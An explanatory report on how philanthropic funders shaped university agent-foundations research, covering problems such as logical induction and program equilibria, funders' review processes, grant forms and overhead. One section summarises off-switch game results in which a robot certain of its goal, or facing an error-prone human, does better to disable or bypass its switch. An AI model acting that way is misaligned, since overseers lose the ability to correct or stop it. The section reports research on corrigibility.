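# How Philanthropic Funding Shaped University Research on Agent Foundations

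## What is agent-foundations research, and who pays universities to do it?

Agent foundations is mathematical research on what agents are and how they should reason, decide and interact, including agents that are part of the world they reason about. An agent is anything that makes choices, such as a person, a firm, a trading program or a robot. Researchers write definitions and prove theorems, drawing on decision theory, game theory and the study of bounded rationality (how to act well with limited time and computing power). Some of the work developed in university departments of philosophy, economics and computer science, and some at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a charity in Berkeley, California, whose staff wanted to know what it would take to build a very capable machine safely. Since the mid-2010s, a few philanthropic funders have also paid professors and students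 to work on such problems.

### Five problems

If a program takes a week to run, an engineer who must act today has to guess its output, even though the code and input already determine it. Researchers call this logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about mathematical facts that an agent has not had time to compute. For example, a sensible reasoner should settle on a probability near one in ten that some remote digit of π is a 7, long before it can compute the digit. Textbook probability theory doesn't help here, because it gives every provable statement a probability of 1 from the start. *Logical Induction* (2016), a paper from MIRI, presents an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language such as arithmetic, including statements about long computations, and improves those probabilities over time.

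The textbook standard for a "sensible" reasoner ignores limits on computing power. It implies that anyone who knows the rules of multiplication already knows the prime factors of every thousand-digit number, which nobody does. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) proposes a weaker standard based on stock trading. It treats the reasoner's probabilities as prices for shares, where a share in a statement pays a dollar if the statement turns out to be true. A trader exploits this market if it can make unlimited profits over time while risking only a limited amount. The reasoner meets the "logical induction criterion" if no trader whose strategy runs in polynomial time can exploit it. Suppose the price of "this digit is a 7" stayed at 30 cents over an endless series of digits, only a tenth of which were 7s. A very simple trader could make unlimited profits by selling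 shares, so a reasoner that meets the criterion can't leave the price there. But the criterion rules out only unlimited profits, so prices may be badly wrong for a long time before they improve.

Newcomb-like problems are decision problems in which someone has predicted the agent's choice, so that standard decision theories disagree. In the original version, a predictor with a good record offers two boxes. The clear box holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $1 million if the predictor expected the player to take it alone, and nothing if the predictor expected the player to take both. Causal decision theory counts only what a choice brings about, and the money is already in place, so it recommends taking both boxes. Evidential decision theory also treats the choice as evidence of what the predictor did, so it compares the average payoffs given each choice. If the predictor is right with probability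 *p*, the opaque box alone is worth *p* × $1,000,000 on average, and both boxes are worth (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Evidential decision theory therefore recommends taking only the opaque box when *p* is above 50.05%. This situation is strange for people but fairly ordinary for software, since one copy of a program predicts another copy perfectly. Most of the writing on Newcomb's problem, according to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), concerns whether to cooperate with an exact copy of oneself.

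The game in that last example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In one version of the game, each player submits a program that receives the other program's source code and outputs a move. A program called CliqueBot cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit CliqueBot, both cooperate, and neither gains by switching, because CliqueBot would defect against any other program. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz gave such outcomes, called program equilibria, their modern definition in 2004. A program equilibrium is a stable outcome of a game in which each player submits a program that can read or simulate the other programs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*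 (2026) expresses this as a Nash equilibrium (no player gains by changing alone) of the game whose moves are programs.

CliqueBot is brittle because one stray comment in the code ends cooperation. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) avoids this with programs that cooperate when they can prove that the opponent will. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) examines a different solution, which uses simulation. A program called εGroundedFairBot cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs the opponent's program and cooperates only if the simulated opponent does. When two of these programs play each other, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, with a chance ε of stopping at every level. With ε at 1%, the chain ends after about 100 levels on average, and every program in it cooperates because the one it simulated did.

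The last problem is how to design a machine that accepts being switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) models a robot that can act without consulting its human overseer, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide. Suppose the robot puts a 60% chance on the action being worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance on −10. Acting is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a human who knows what she wants will allow the good action and stop the bad one, so waiting is worth 6 on average. The robot therefore has a reason to leave the switch alone, but only because it is uncertain. A robot certain of +10 would gain nothing by waiting.

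Human error weakens the argument. If the human makes the wrong call a fraction *q* of the time, waiting is worth 6 − 10*q*, and above 40% error the robot does better to bypass her. The robot that is certain of +10 does better to bypass her at any error rate above zero. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves more generally that a robot with no uncertainty will disable its switch when the human is only boundedly rational. The off-switch game belongs with assistance games, in which a machine and a person share the person's goal but only the person knows what it is.

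### Theorems, experiments and neighbours

Researchers can study all of these problems without a trained model. Most AI safety research requires one, because researchers take a neural network, inspect or retrain it, and measure what changes. Their findings apply to that network and may apply to similar ones. A theorem holds for every agent that meets its assumptions, including agents nobody has built yet, but real systems may not meet those assumptions.

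The mathematician Andrew Critch drew the same boundary in an overview of AI research areas that he wrote around 2020. He described agent foundations as covering "fundamental definitions and theorems pertaining to the concept of agency", and treated interpretability (working out what happens inside trained networks) as a separate area. He gave agent foundations 8 out of 10 for educational value, the highest mark on his list, but only 3 out of 10 for direct help in preventing catastrophe. He also thought the area was badly neglected. He estimated that MIRI produced about half of the world's progress in it, and academic work had hardly grown in five years. His best examples came mostly from MIRI and two university groups, Vincent Conitzer's at Duke and Joseph Halpern's at Cornell.

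Critch calls these scores entirely subjective. He had also worked at MIRI and helped set up the Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of the funders discussed below. But he wrote before the large gifts of 2021, so his overview is a useful, if rough, baseline for what universities were doing without them.

The field's apparent size also depends on what one counts. Economists and computer scientists studied games in which players submit programs long before anyone spoke of agent foundations. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* cites papers from 1984 and 1988 for the CliqueBot idea, and the references of *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* include articles from *Economics and Philosophy* (1987) and *Theory and Decision* (1990). The work on *Robust Cooperation* began at a MIRI workshop in April 2013, and a grant from the US National Science Foundation partly supported one of its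 authors, Patrick LaVictoire.

Many of the professors whom philanthropists later paid were game theorists or philosophers who had worked on related questions for years. If this report left out that earlier work, grants would seem to have created interests the professors already had. Multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains several learning systems by trial and error in a shared environment, is a borderline case. It is experimental, but its researchers borrow concepts from game theory, and some of the same funders pay for it.

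### The funders

Six funders appear repeatedly. The largest began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It made its grants as Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025, when it took the name Coefficient Giving. For most of its history, its people worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures" (Coefficient Giving, *The Story Behind Our New Name*, 2025), so the money in older Open Philanthropy grants is, for practical purposes, Tuna and Moskovitz's.

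The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which calls itself a "virtual fund", organises the assessment of applications, and donors then pay. It started with about $2 million from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and its main round in 2026 came to $63.64 million. Universities get little of this directly. Entries naming a university in the 2026 list total roughly $1.3 million, or 2% of the round, and several of those are unrelated to agent foundations.

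The Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss association, became Polaris Ventures in July 2022, according to the *Polaris Ventures* entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. It later became Macroscopic Ventures. Earlier versions of the *Polaris Ventures* entry put its assets at about $45 million in late 2020, $350 million in late May 2021 and $550 million that September, mostly in holdings that are hard to sell. By July 2022 the figure was around $200 million. The forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* entry lists early stakes in the AI company Anthropic among the association's past investments.

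In May 2021, in the middle of that climb, the centre committed $15 million to create the Cooperative AI Foundation. That was a third of its assets a few months earlier, and about 4% of its assets by the end of the month. The foundation has since found other partners. Its *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) offers up to $1 million per project for testbeds, monitoring and the study of large populations of AI agents, work that is very different from proving theorems.

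The two remaining funders are older. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a London charity, studies s-risks, meaning risks of suffering on an enormous scale. Its *CLR Fund* lists 46 grants, many of them to individual students and researchers. The Future of Life Institute has much more to spend, and gave away $26.7 million in 2025. Its *Finances* credits Elon Musk with the seed money for what it calls the world's first academic grant programme in AI safety, and names Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, as the institute's largest donor by far. The institute's remit, according to its *Our mission*, includes biotechnology as well as AI.

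| Funder | Whose money | Since | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving | Mainly Good Ventures (Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz) | Name chosen in 2014; independent from 2017 | Help others as much as possible with the resources available |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Mainly Jaan Tallinn; also Jed McCaleb and, in 2026, Dustin Moskovitz | 2019 | Improve humanity's long-term prospects |
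| Center for Emerging Risk Research, now Macroscopic Ventures | Its own assets | 2019 | At first, a better life for future generations; now, fewer risks from conflict and AI misuse, and AI welfare |
| Cooperative AI Foundation | $15 million from the Center for Emerging Risk Research; later partners | 2021 | Make advanced AI better at cooperating, for the benefit of all |
| Center on Long-Term Risk's fund | Pooled donations | 2018 | Reduce s-risks, particularly from advanced AI |
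| Future of Life Institute | Mainly Vitalik Buterin; Elon Musk at the start | 2014 | Steer powerful technology towards benefiting life and away from extreme risks |

The funders in the six rows are less separate than they look. Emerging Risk money, in particular, reaches universities by more than one route. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcements* reports that the foundation gave its first major grant, of $500,000, to Conitzer's new laboratory at Carnegie Mellon, and that the Emerging Risk centre itself promised a further $3 million. The $500,000 came out of the $15 million, so adding all three figures together counts it twice.

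There may be a third route, through the Center on Long-Term Risk. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* names Macroscopic Ventures among the charity's donors, and the charity's fund makes grants to academics. But the charity takes donations for its own work separately from donations to the fund, so it is unclear whether Macroscopic's money reaches academics this way. The overlap in people is clearer. Center for Emerging Risk Research's *Transparency* (2021) lists Jonas Vollmer as a board member, and he also helped manage the Center on Long-Term Risk's fund in its early years. Jesse Clifton, a grantmaking officer at Macroscopic Ventures, is a trustee of the Cooperative AI Foundation.

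Such ties are not limited to the Swiss money. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund have both supported the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tallinn sits on the Future of Life Institute's board, and Moskovitz now gives through two of the six funders. These ties matter when judging additionality (the difference a grant made compared with what would have happened without it), because if one funder turned a professor down, the other five were not wholly independent alternatives.

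The funders' criteria make additionality even harder to judge. Coefficient Giving and the Cooperative AI Foundation both look for work on problems that are neglected and tractable. A problem is more tractable if a given amount of skilled work is more likely to yield publishable progress on it. These criteria can conflict, because professors might well have taken up a problem without a grant if they could make quick progress on it. It is unclear whether funders backed problems that academics could already solve or made problems solvable by paying for people and time.

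## How do the funders decide what to support?

Funders rarely explain in public why they backed or refused a piece of mathematics. The main exception is Open Philanthropy's published account of its 2016 decision about how much to give MIRI. It is still the most detailed judgment of agent foundations by any funder.

### The 2016 review of MIRI

MIRI was spending about $2 million a year and hoped to expand. A grant of $1.5 million a year for two years would have let it hire four to six more full-time researchers. But Open Philanthropy couldn't easily tell whether the research was any good. MIRI worked outside mainstream academia, on problems that often belonged to no particular subfield, so there was no obvious group of experts to ask. Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, began by asking MIRI for its most noteworthy results of the previous 18 months.

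MIRI sent four papers and one result, logical induction, that it had not yet written up. *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015), by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, concerns theorem provers, programs that build and check formal proofs. It gives one kind of prover a way to reason about its own conclusions without running into paradox. The other three papers, like logical induction, concern logical uncertainty. Vanessa Kosoy's draft *Optimal Predictors* proposes a standard for good guesses about questions that take too much computation to answer. *Inductive Coherence* is about learning which mathematical statements prove or refute which others. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* is about learning from statistical patterns when the right answers may arrive very late.

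Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff, because it wanted to know what the next few hires might achieve. It also wanted to avoid older papers that one of its advisers, Paul Christiano, might have helped write.

The review had four technical advisers, Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, and two of them read each written paper. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. It found only one outside reader for Fallenstein and Kumar's paper, since hardly anyone had the right background. MIRI wanted to keep logical induction confidential for the time being, so no outsider saw it. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, heard about it in person and wrote their own reviews. Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda and how it related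 to making AI safe. At the end, he, Beckstead, the advisers and Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, met for a full day to compare impressions.

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress, and that MIRI's agenda had little potential to reduce the risks of advanced AI compared with other research Open Philanthropy might support. It called the second conclusion "particularly tentative" because some advisers thought that versions of the research could be very valuable if pursued effectively.

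On progress, the readers mostly found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". They disagreed about Kosoy's draft. Fallenstein and Kumar's paper was the clear exception, and its reviewer thought that relatively few computer scientists could have written it. The output as a whole looked to the advisers like one to three years' work by an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor. They stressed the lack of a supervisor because they thought a supervised student would have done substantially more in the same time. Universities routinely provide supervision, so the comparison suggests that progress was slow partly because of where people were doing the research, and not only because the problems were difficult.

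The advisers generally doubted that solving MIRI's research problems would be crucial to making AI safe. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years.

Open Philanthropy therefore decided against $1.5 million a year and gave $500,000 for one year. It had several reasons to give something. Its assessment might be wrong, and Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these questions longest, was also the most optimistic about MIRI. Hardly anyone else would pay for such research. MIRI had also been early to explain why a machine's goals might differ from those of its makers, and its senior staff had spent a lot of time on the review. Open Philanthropy thought it could justify any figure between zero and $1.5 million a year, and chose the one that best signalled its attitude.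 The sum was similar to what it expected to give good, but not the very best, academic grantees. In the same year, it gave about $5.5 million to a new centre at Berkeley.

### How much did the reviews prove?

Before the reviews, MIRI told Open Philanthropy that readers were unlikely to be impressed without far more discussion than they had time for, whether or not the research was going well. If that was right, the reviews were weak evidence about the quality of the research. For example, if reviewers would be unimpressed by 90% of weak papers of this kind and 80% of strong ones, one bad review should lower someone's estimate of the chance that MIRI was doing strong work from 50% to only 47%.

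Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, had predicted an 8% chance that the outside reviewers would call *Asymptotic Convergence* a good result, and a 20% chance for *Inductive Coherence*. He later attributed part of the trouble to a misunderstanding. He had meant to warn Open Philanthropy that the papers were weak evidence of MIRI's technical ability. Its staff thought he was warning them only about the outside reviewers, and they kept giving weight to their own advisers' opinions of the papers.

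In its public reply, MIRI (2016) acknowledged that the reviews were "generally negative" and accepted most of the criticism as reasonable. Its main defence was that the two papers the reviewers had dismissed as unimportant led directly to logical induction. Soares later explained that each paper gives a reasoner one useful ability, but the obvious ways of achieving the two abilities are incompatible. MIRI valued the papers because they had exposed this conflict, which logical induction then resolved. Soares thought the reviewers had mostly judged how hard the proofs were, and the proof in *Asymptotic Convergence* had taken less than a week.

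That account of the outside reviews is plausible, but it doesn't explain Dewey's doubts. He remained unconvinced after about 100 hours and many conversations with MIRI's staff. Soares said this surprised him, and admitted that he had answered Dewey's questions poorly until late in the process. MIRI had a stronger complaint about the choice of papers. It had also submitted one written for academic readers, on how agents can learn to predict each other, but Open Philanthropy left it out because it didn't meet other criteria. The review may therefore have underrated how well MIRI could do by ordinary academic standards.

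### Dewey's essay and the 2017 renewal

Dewey set out his own views in a 2017 essay, beginning with the best case he could make for MIRI's research. People may be unable to correct an AI system once it is powerful enough. If its designers have no satisfying account of how it should reason and make decisions, they will probably make many mistakes, and even minor ones could be catastrophic. Dewey agreed that existing theories, including causal decision theory, were unsatisfactory, but he doubted that better ones would help in time.

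Dewey gave about a 25% chance that theories of this kind would apply to early advanced AI systems at all, partly because he couldn't find a single case in which a complete set of axioms had helped anyone design or repair a real system. He thought a mature version of MIRI's theory had about a 20% chance of helping significantly if people did little other safety research, and around 10% if they did more. He thought it more promising to train machines to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, and if that worked, the theory would have little to add.

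Soares replied that MIRI wanted a general understanding that would make many failures easier to avoid, not a way to prevent one particular failure. He compared the mistakes he feared to a choice programmers made in the early 1970s about how the language C marks the end of a piece of text. The choice looked minor at the time but was still a major source of security holes decades later.

Dewey also took it as a bad sign that so few AI researchers championed the work. But he was fairly sure that MIRI had significantly advanced decision theory, even though few professional philosophers had taken up its ideas. He attributed this to poor communication and social barriers. He treated the two cases differently because a handful of philosophers who had studied MIRI's decision theory closely thought well of it, while he knew of no comparable group of AI researchers who could vouch for the rest of MIRI's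 work.

Even a 10% chance made him want to fund some of this research, since other funders and researchers were likely to neglect it. But he thought MIRI was already about the right size and was ambivalent about paying for it to grow.

Later that year, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. The annual amount, $1.25 million, was two and a half times the earlier grant, and the total was more than the $3 million over two years that Open Philanthropy had turned down in 2016. Open Philanthropy's main stated reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety. It had not previously found anyone of that standing who was so excited about MIRI's technical work. It was also less worried about appearing to endorse MIRI, because it had since made several other grants in AI safety.

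On balance, its advisers still left Open Philanthropy sceptical that the research was valuable, but it had become more confident that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. One enthusiastic reviewer did a great deal to raise MIRI's funding, though Open Philanthropy said that it wouldn't generally give any lab this much because of one review, and that MIRI's earlier record also counted.

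### The S-process

At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, one enthusiastic assessor is often enough for a project to get a grant. The fund's S-process (the S stands for "simulation") converts several assessors' numerical judgments into grant amounts without requiring the assessors to agree.

The donor, usually Jaan Tallinn, chooses the assessors. They read the applications, and each assessor draws a curve for every group they might support. The curve shows how much good the next dollar would do, given how much money the group has already received. The simplest curve is a straight line set by two numbers, the value of the first dollar and the amount at which another dollar would be worth nothing. Assessors can also bend the line.

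Software then simulates the spending. As Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) explains, the assessors take turns, and at each turn the software gives some money to the group whose next dollar that assessor values most. In one earlier round it moved $1,000 at a time. Money from any assessor moves a group down every assessor's curve. The assessors look at the results, vote on which disagreements to discuss, and revise their numbers. The donor also draws a curve for each assessor, based on how much he values another dollar in that person's hands, so the people he trusts most direct more of the money. He can also adjust the final amounts.

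Two hypothetical assessors, Ruth and Omar, have $100,000 each to give. Ruth values the first dollar to a small group of theorists at 10 points, and each further dollar at less, down to zero at $200,000. She values the first dollar to a large policy institute at 4 points, falling to zero at $1 million. Omar values the first dollar to the institute at 10 points, also falling to zero at $1 million, and sees no value in funding the theorists.

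All of Omar's money goes to the institute, and all of Ruth's goes to the theorists. Even when Ruth has only $1,000 left, another dollar is worth about 5 points to her if it goes to the theorists and 3.6 if it goes to the institute, which by then has almost $100,000 from Omar. The theorists end up with $100,000, although half of the assessors think they deserve nothing.

Suppose Ruth and Omar average their curves and spend the $200,000 together. The theorists' first dollar scores 5 points, and the institute's first dollar scores 7. Even after the institute has received the whole $200,000, its next dollar would score 5.6, so the theorists get nothing. They also get nothing from a panel that requires both assessors to approve.

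| Rule | Theorists | Policy institute |
|---|---|---|
| S-process, equal shares | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| S-process, donor gives Omar three times Ruth's share | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| Average of the two assessors' curves | $0 | $200,000 |
| Both assessors must approve | $0 | $200,000 |

Omar can try to change Ruth's mind, but he can't block her grant. Assessors in the real process can publicly disown a recommendation, but that doesn't block it either. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) still lists a $667,000 recommendation for the biotechnology company Ovelle Bio, even though at least two assessors disowned it.

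The recommendation for MIRI in the same round looks a lot like the one for Ruth's theorists. The fund had divided twelve assessors into a Main Track of six and two tracks of three, one for fairness and one for freedom, but assessors often backed applications outside their own track. The Freedom Track recommended $1,561,000 for MIRI, the Main Track $46,000 and the Fairness Track nothing. The fund also runs a simulated assessor that averages everyone's curves, and this assessor recommended nothing for MIRI.

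Each track's total combines several assessors, so these figures don't prove that a single person was responsible. The low Main Track figure may reflect conflicts of interest rather than dislike of MIRI, since two of the track's six members, Soares and Malo Bourgon, were leaders of MIRI. In an earlier round, assessors with a conflict of interest could answer questions about a group but couldn't fund it. If the same rule applied in 2025, only four Main Track assessors could have supported MIRI. MIRI also couldn't count on receiving the full $1,607,000, because $1,392,000 of it was a pledge by Tallinn to match, dollar for dollar, what MIRI raised from other donors by the end of the year.

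A project that only a minority of assessors choose can later win broader support. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $103,000, all from the Freedom Track, for the Eisenstat research programme, an agent-foundations project that receives some of its money through MIRI. A year later the programme got $593,000. The largest part came from the Main Track, and some came from the simulated average assessor. The publicly named members of the Main Track were all new, so the broader support may have come more from new assessors than from earlier ones changing their minds.

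Tallinn can also ignore the result. In 2023 the S-process arrived at $223,000 for the physicist Max Tegmark's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but Tallinn had already decided independently to give it $1 million. Other donors can use the assessors' curves because they also cover money that Tallinn doesn't provide. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) offers recommendations beyond his budget.

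The curves depend on the judgment of the assessors who draw them. According to *SFF is very suboptimal*, a critique of the fund, one experienced assessor at first entered numbers implying that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million. The assessor raised the limit for some groups after the critique's author objected. The author also complains that assessors don't divide up the work, so each has to consider every application that might be of interest. With so many applications to consider, assessors are likely to rely on what they already know about a group.

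Oliver Habryka, who helped build the S-process, says in *Podcast: Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects* that he is proud of the work but thinks the fund has been risk-averse and opinionated about which grants it allows. If he is right, an unusual project needs both an enthusiastic assessor and fund managers who are willing to allow the grant.

### A majority of three

The Center on Long-Term Risk uses a more familiar method for its fund. Three managers consider each application, and two votes decide it. If Ruth and Omar sat on such a panel, the third manager would decide whether to fund the theorists, and Ruth's enthusiasm would count for no more than a mild yes. Two managers who mildly approved of a project could also fund it even if nobody was excited about it. In the S-process, that project would get money only after the assessors had funded everything they liked better.

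A majority vote can still produce risky grants. The fund's managers disagreed about the merit of a University of Michigan project on bargaining between machines, but decided it was "a bet worth taking". The $251,060 grant is the largest the fund has made. They compromised on the amount for another team, which asked for $75,000 to model races to build powerful technologies. One outside reader examined the plan in detail and was tentatively negative about it. The managers gave the team $20,000, mainly as an investment in its members' careers, and encouraged it to consider other lines of research.

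The fund is less strict about conflicts of interest. It doesn't make grants to the Center on Long-Term Risk or its affiliated projects, but it supports former employees. Johannes Treutlein received an initial $95,596 for a master's degree in computer science, and Tobias Pulver received $63,456 for one in political science. In both cases, two of the three managers had worked with the applicant. The fund says it considered the conflict carefully and that the third manager was also in favour. But two votes are a majority, so under the fund's present rule the third manager's opinion could not have changed the outcome. The managers noted that "grants in our existing network are particularly cost-effective for us to make", though they were also spending time getting to know other applicants.

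### What each method favours

Expert reviews like those Open Philanthropy commissioned favour work that a qualified stranger can judge from a paper. Fallenstein and Kumar's paper appeared at an established conference on theorem proving, and once Open Philanthropy had found a reviewer, that person could tell how difficult the work was. Few people are qualified to judge work on a new kind of problem. A funder that relies on expert reviews will therefore tend to find established academic problems more tractable than new ones, even if it is looking for neglected research. MIRI overcame this disadvantage in 2017 only when a respected outsider took an interest.

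New problems do better under the S-process, provided that at least one assessor already believes in them. But the process also favours applicants who can use a lot of money. Suppose an assessor values the first dollar to two groups equally, but thinks one can use $100,000 and the other $1 million. If the assessor has $110,000 to give, the software will put $10,000 into the smaller group and $100,000 into the larger one, because the value of another dollar falls ten times faster at the smaller group. A professor who wants to take on one more doctoral student is like the smaller group, and a charity that hopes to double its staff is like the larger one. This may be one reason universities receive so little of the fund's money, although it's also possible that few professors apply.

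At the Center on Long-Term Risk's fund, the applicant often matters more than the project. About three-quarters of its grants were below $50,000, so the managers could take a chance on a person even when they had little hope for the research. In 2019 Jaime Sevilla asked for £10,000 to work out when actions are time-sensitive. The managers thought it "probably very difficult" to get significant new insights from such foundational research, but gave him the money. They said they might have refused if they hadn't been impressed by his draft paper on quantum computing and AI alignment.

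## How can a grant change what a professor studies?

Nobody can order a tenured professor to change subject. A funder can only change what the professor can afford, such as students, free time, staff or equipment, and hope that her research changes as a result. How much say the funder gets depends largely on the form of the grant.

### Who chooses the problems?

A funder that pays to found a centre makes one big decision at the start. When Open Philanthropy paid for Berkeley's new centre in 2016, it backed a director and a broad mission, and the professors and students then picked their own problems. The funder's next real chance to influence the work comes when the money runs out.

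General support for a named researcher gives the recipient just as much discretion over what to study. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists "general support" as the purpose of almost every grant it recommends, including $170,000 in 2025 for Angelina Wang's Responsible AI Lab at Cornell University. Assessors can judge a researcher's past work, but the researcher is free to change direction once the money arrives.

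A student stipend mostly buys time for research. In 2020 the Center on Long-Term Risk's fund awarded $36,080.69 to Anthony DiGiovanni, a doctoral student in statistics at the University of Michigan. The grant covered a semester's tuition, about $25,300, and $2,700 a month for four months. DiGiovanni would otherwise have worked as a teaching assistant on an introductory class, and he estimated that the grant would free 15 hours a week for 15 weeks. By that estimate, the fund paid about $160 for each of 225 hours. He planned to spend the time on s-risks and on multi-agent reinforcement learning, which he could combine with his doctorate.

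A teaching buy-out, which pays a university to release an academic from teaching, also funds research time, but usually for a stated topic. The same fund paid $15,277 in 2023 for Nathaniel Sauerberg to study safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to a game that cannot leave any player worse off. The Cambridge philosopher Arif Ahmed also had a buy-out. Applicants normally propose the topic themselves, so these grants probably let them do work they already wanted to do.

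With a project grant, the funder approves a plan in advance, sometimes after publishing a call that lists the topics it wants. For example, the fund's Michigan grant on bargaining between machines funded the computer scientist Michael Wellman's plan to extend empirical game-theoretic analysis, which uses simulations to study games too complicated to write down. Over two years, the money would pay for part of Wellman's time and part of a senior scientist's, one graduate student, travel and computing.

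Wellman needed little persuading, though the arrangement looks like tight control. He was already affiliated with Berkeley's centre, had received money from the Future of Life Institute and had spoken at a MIRI workshop. A detailed plan may match exactly what the professor wanted as well as what the funder wanted.

A fiscal sponsor is a charity that receives and manages money for a project that isn't a legal entity. Using one changes who handles the money but not who chooses the research problems. Some university groups use a similar arrangement even though their university could take the money itself. In 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $329,000 for the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory, to be paid to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a small charity in California.

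### How BERI helps university groups

A grant can change what a professor studies mostly because universities are slow. BERI, which started in February 2017, hires people and buys things for researchers who would have trouble doing so through their own institutions. Its first important partner was the Center for Human-Compatible AI, then new at Berkeley.

In its first proposal to Open Philanthropy, BERI (2017) gave two examples of how it had helped the centre. The centre had arranged a workshop at short notice and outside working hours, when no university staff were available to help, so BERI hired an event coordinator. A student, Smitha Milli, had been maintaining the centre's website. BERI's contractor took over and usually made changes the day she asked for them.

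This help is minor, but BERI also wanted to hire machine learning engineers. A small charity can try out several contractors on short projects, typically two months long, and keep the best one. BERI's engineers would reproduce published results, turn theoretical algorithms into working software and measure how well they performed. BERI pointed out that this work does little for young academics, who need to write papers, but may impress employers in industry. A professor who wanted it done would otherwise have to ask a student to neglect their own career. With an engineer, she can take up questions she might have dropped as too laborious.

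Open Philanthropy gave BERI the $403,890 it had asked for. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* (2017) explains that academic institutions often struggle to spend money flexibly on support services. Open Philanthropy later gave BERI more than $1.1 million to help set up a computing cluster for the centre and hire a part-time administrator to run it. By 2023, BERI had provided over $6 million of support to groups at Berkeley, Oxford, Stanford, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere.

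A computing cluster is of little use to someone trying to prove a theorem. BERI offered theorists a typesetter and an illustrator for their papers, but its most expensive services suit experimental work and may have led some groups to do more of it. It is hard to tell how much difference this made. BERI said it would consider each request's "replaceability", which is close to additionality. It planned to keep estimates of the hours it saved, but to share them only with funders.

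### Overhead

Universities usually add a charge to each grant for indirect costs, or overhead, such as utility bills, buildings and administrative staff. In 2025, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) planned to cap these charges at 15%. The Institute for Progress' *American science should take a lot more risks* estimates that the cap would cut biomedical funding by $4 billion a year if it survived in court.

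The Center on Long-Term Risk's fund has a lower cap, letting universities charge at most 10% of direct costs (the costs of the research itself) for overhead. Under that rule, a university could keep about $22,800 of a $251,060 grant like Wellman's, and about $228,200 would go to research. If the university charged 60% instead, only about $156,900 would go to research.

The cap on overhead leaves more of a donor's money for research, but the university still has to pay for costs such as heating. It may therefore be less keen on a grant that pays 10% for overhead than on a government grant that covers overhead in full. The shortfall is smaller for theorists, who need an office and a whiteboard, than for researchers who need laboratories.

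If BERI hires an engineer itself, the university normally has no grant on which to charge overhead, but BERI has running costs of its own. In 2017 it budgeted $162,490 for core operations and $241,400 for contractors to help the centre over the next year and a half, or 67 cents for core operations for every dollar for contractors. That isn't quite the same as a university's overhead rate, because BERI was new and its core staff also organised the help. Still, going through a charity isn't obviously cheaper, and its main advantage is speed.

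### What does it cost to move a scientist?

Economists have tried to measure how far money changes the direction of research. Most of their evidence is from biomedicine, because the NIH keeps good records of who applied for what.

Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied NIH calls that set aside money for particular topics. Scientists can instead enter the NIH's open competitions with projects of their own choosing, which is easier than answering a call on an unfamiliar topic. The size of the call therefore shows how much money it takes to get scientists to apply on an unfamiliar topic.

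Myers measured how close each call was to each scientist's earlier publications, using an algorithm that scores two texts as similar if they share many terms, especially rare ones. Among the 20.2 million resulting pairs of a scientist and a call, the scientist applied in only about one in 1,800.

Competition complicates the analysis because a call that offers more money also attracts more rivals, which makes it less attractive to each of them. To estimate how many rivals each scientist would have expected, Myers predicted every scientist's chance of applying from the call's features and its similarity to the scientist's work, then added up everyone else's chances. He didn't count the actual rivals because some calls are popular for reasons that don't appear in the data.

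Similarity to a scientist's past work affected her decision to apply far more than money did. In one version of the model, a call one standard deviation (a common unit of spread) closer to her past work raised her chance of applying by 17.5 in 10,000, while one standard deviation more money raised it by only 4.1 in 10,000. The effect of similarity was concentrated among the closest matches. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being in the closest 1% had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

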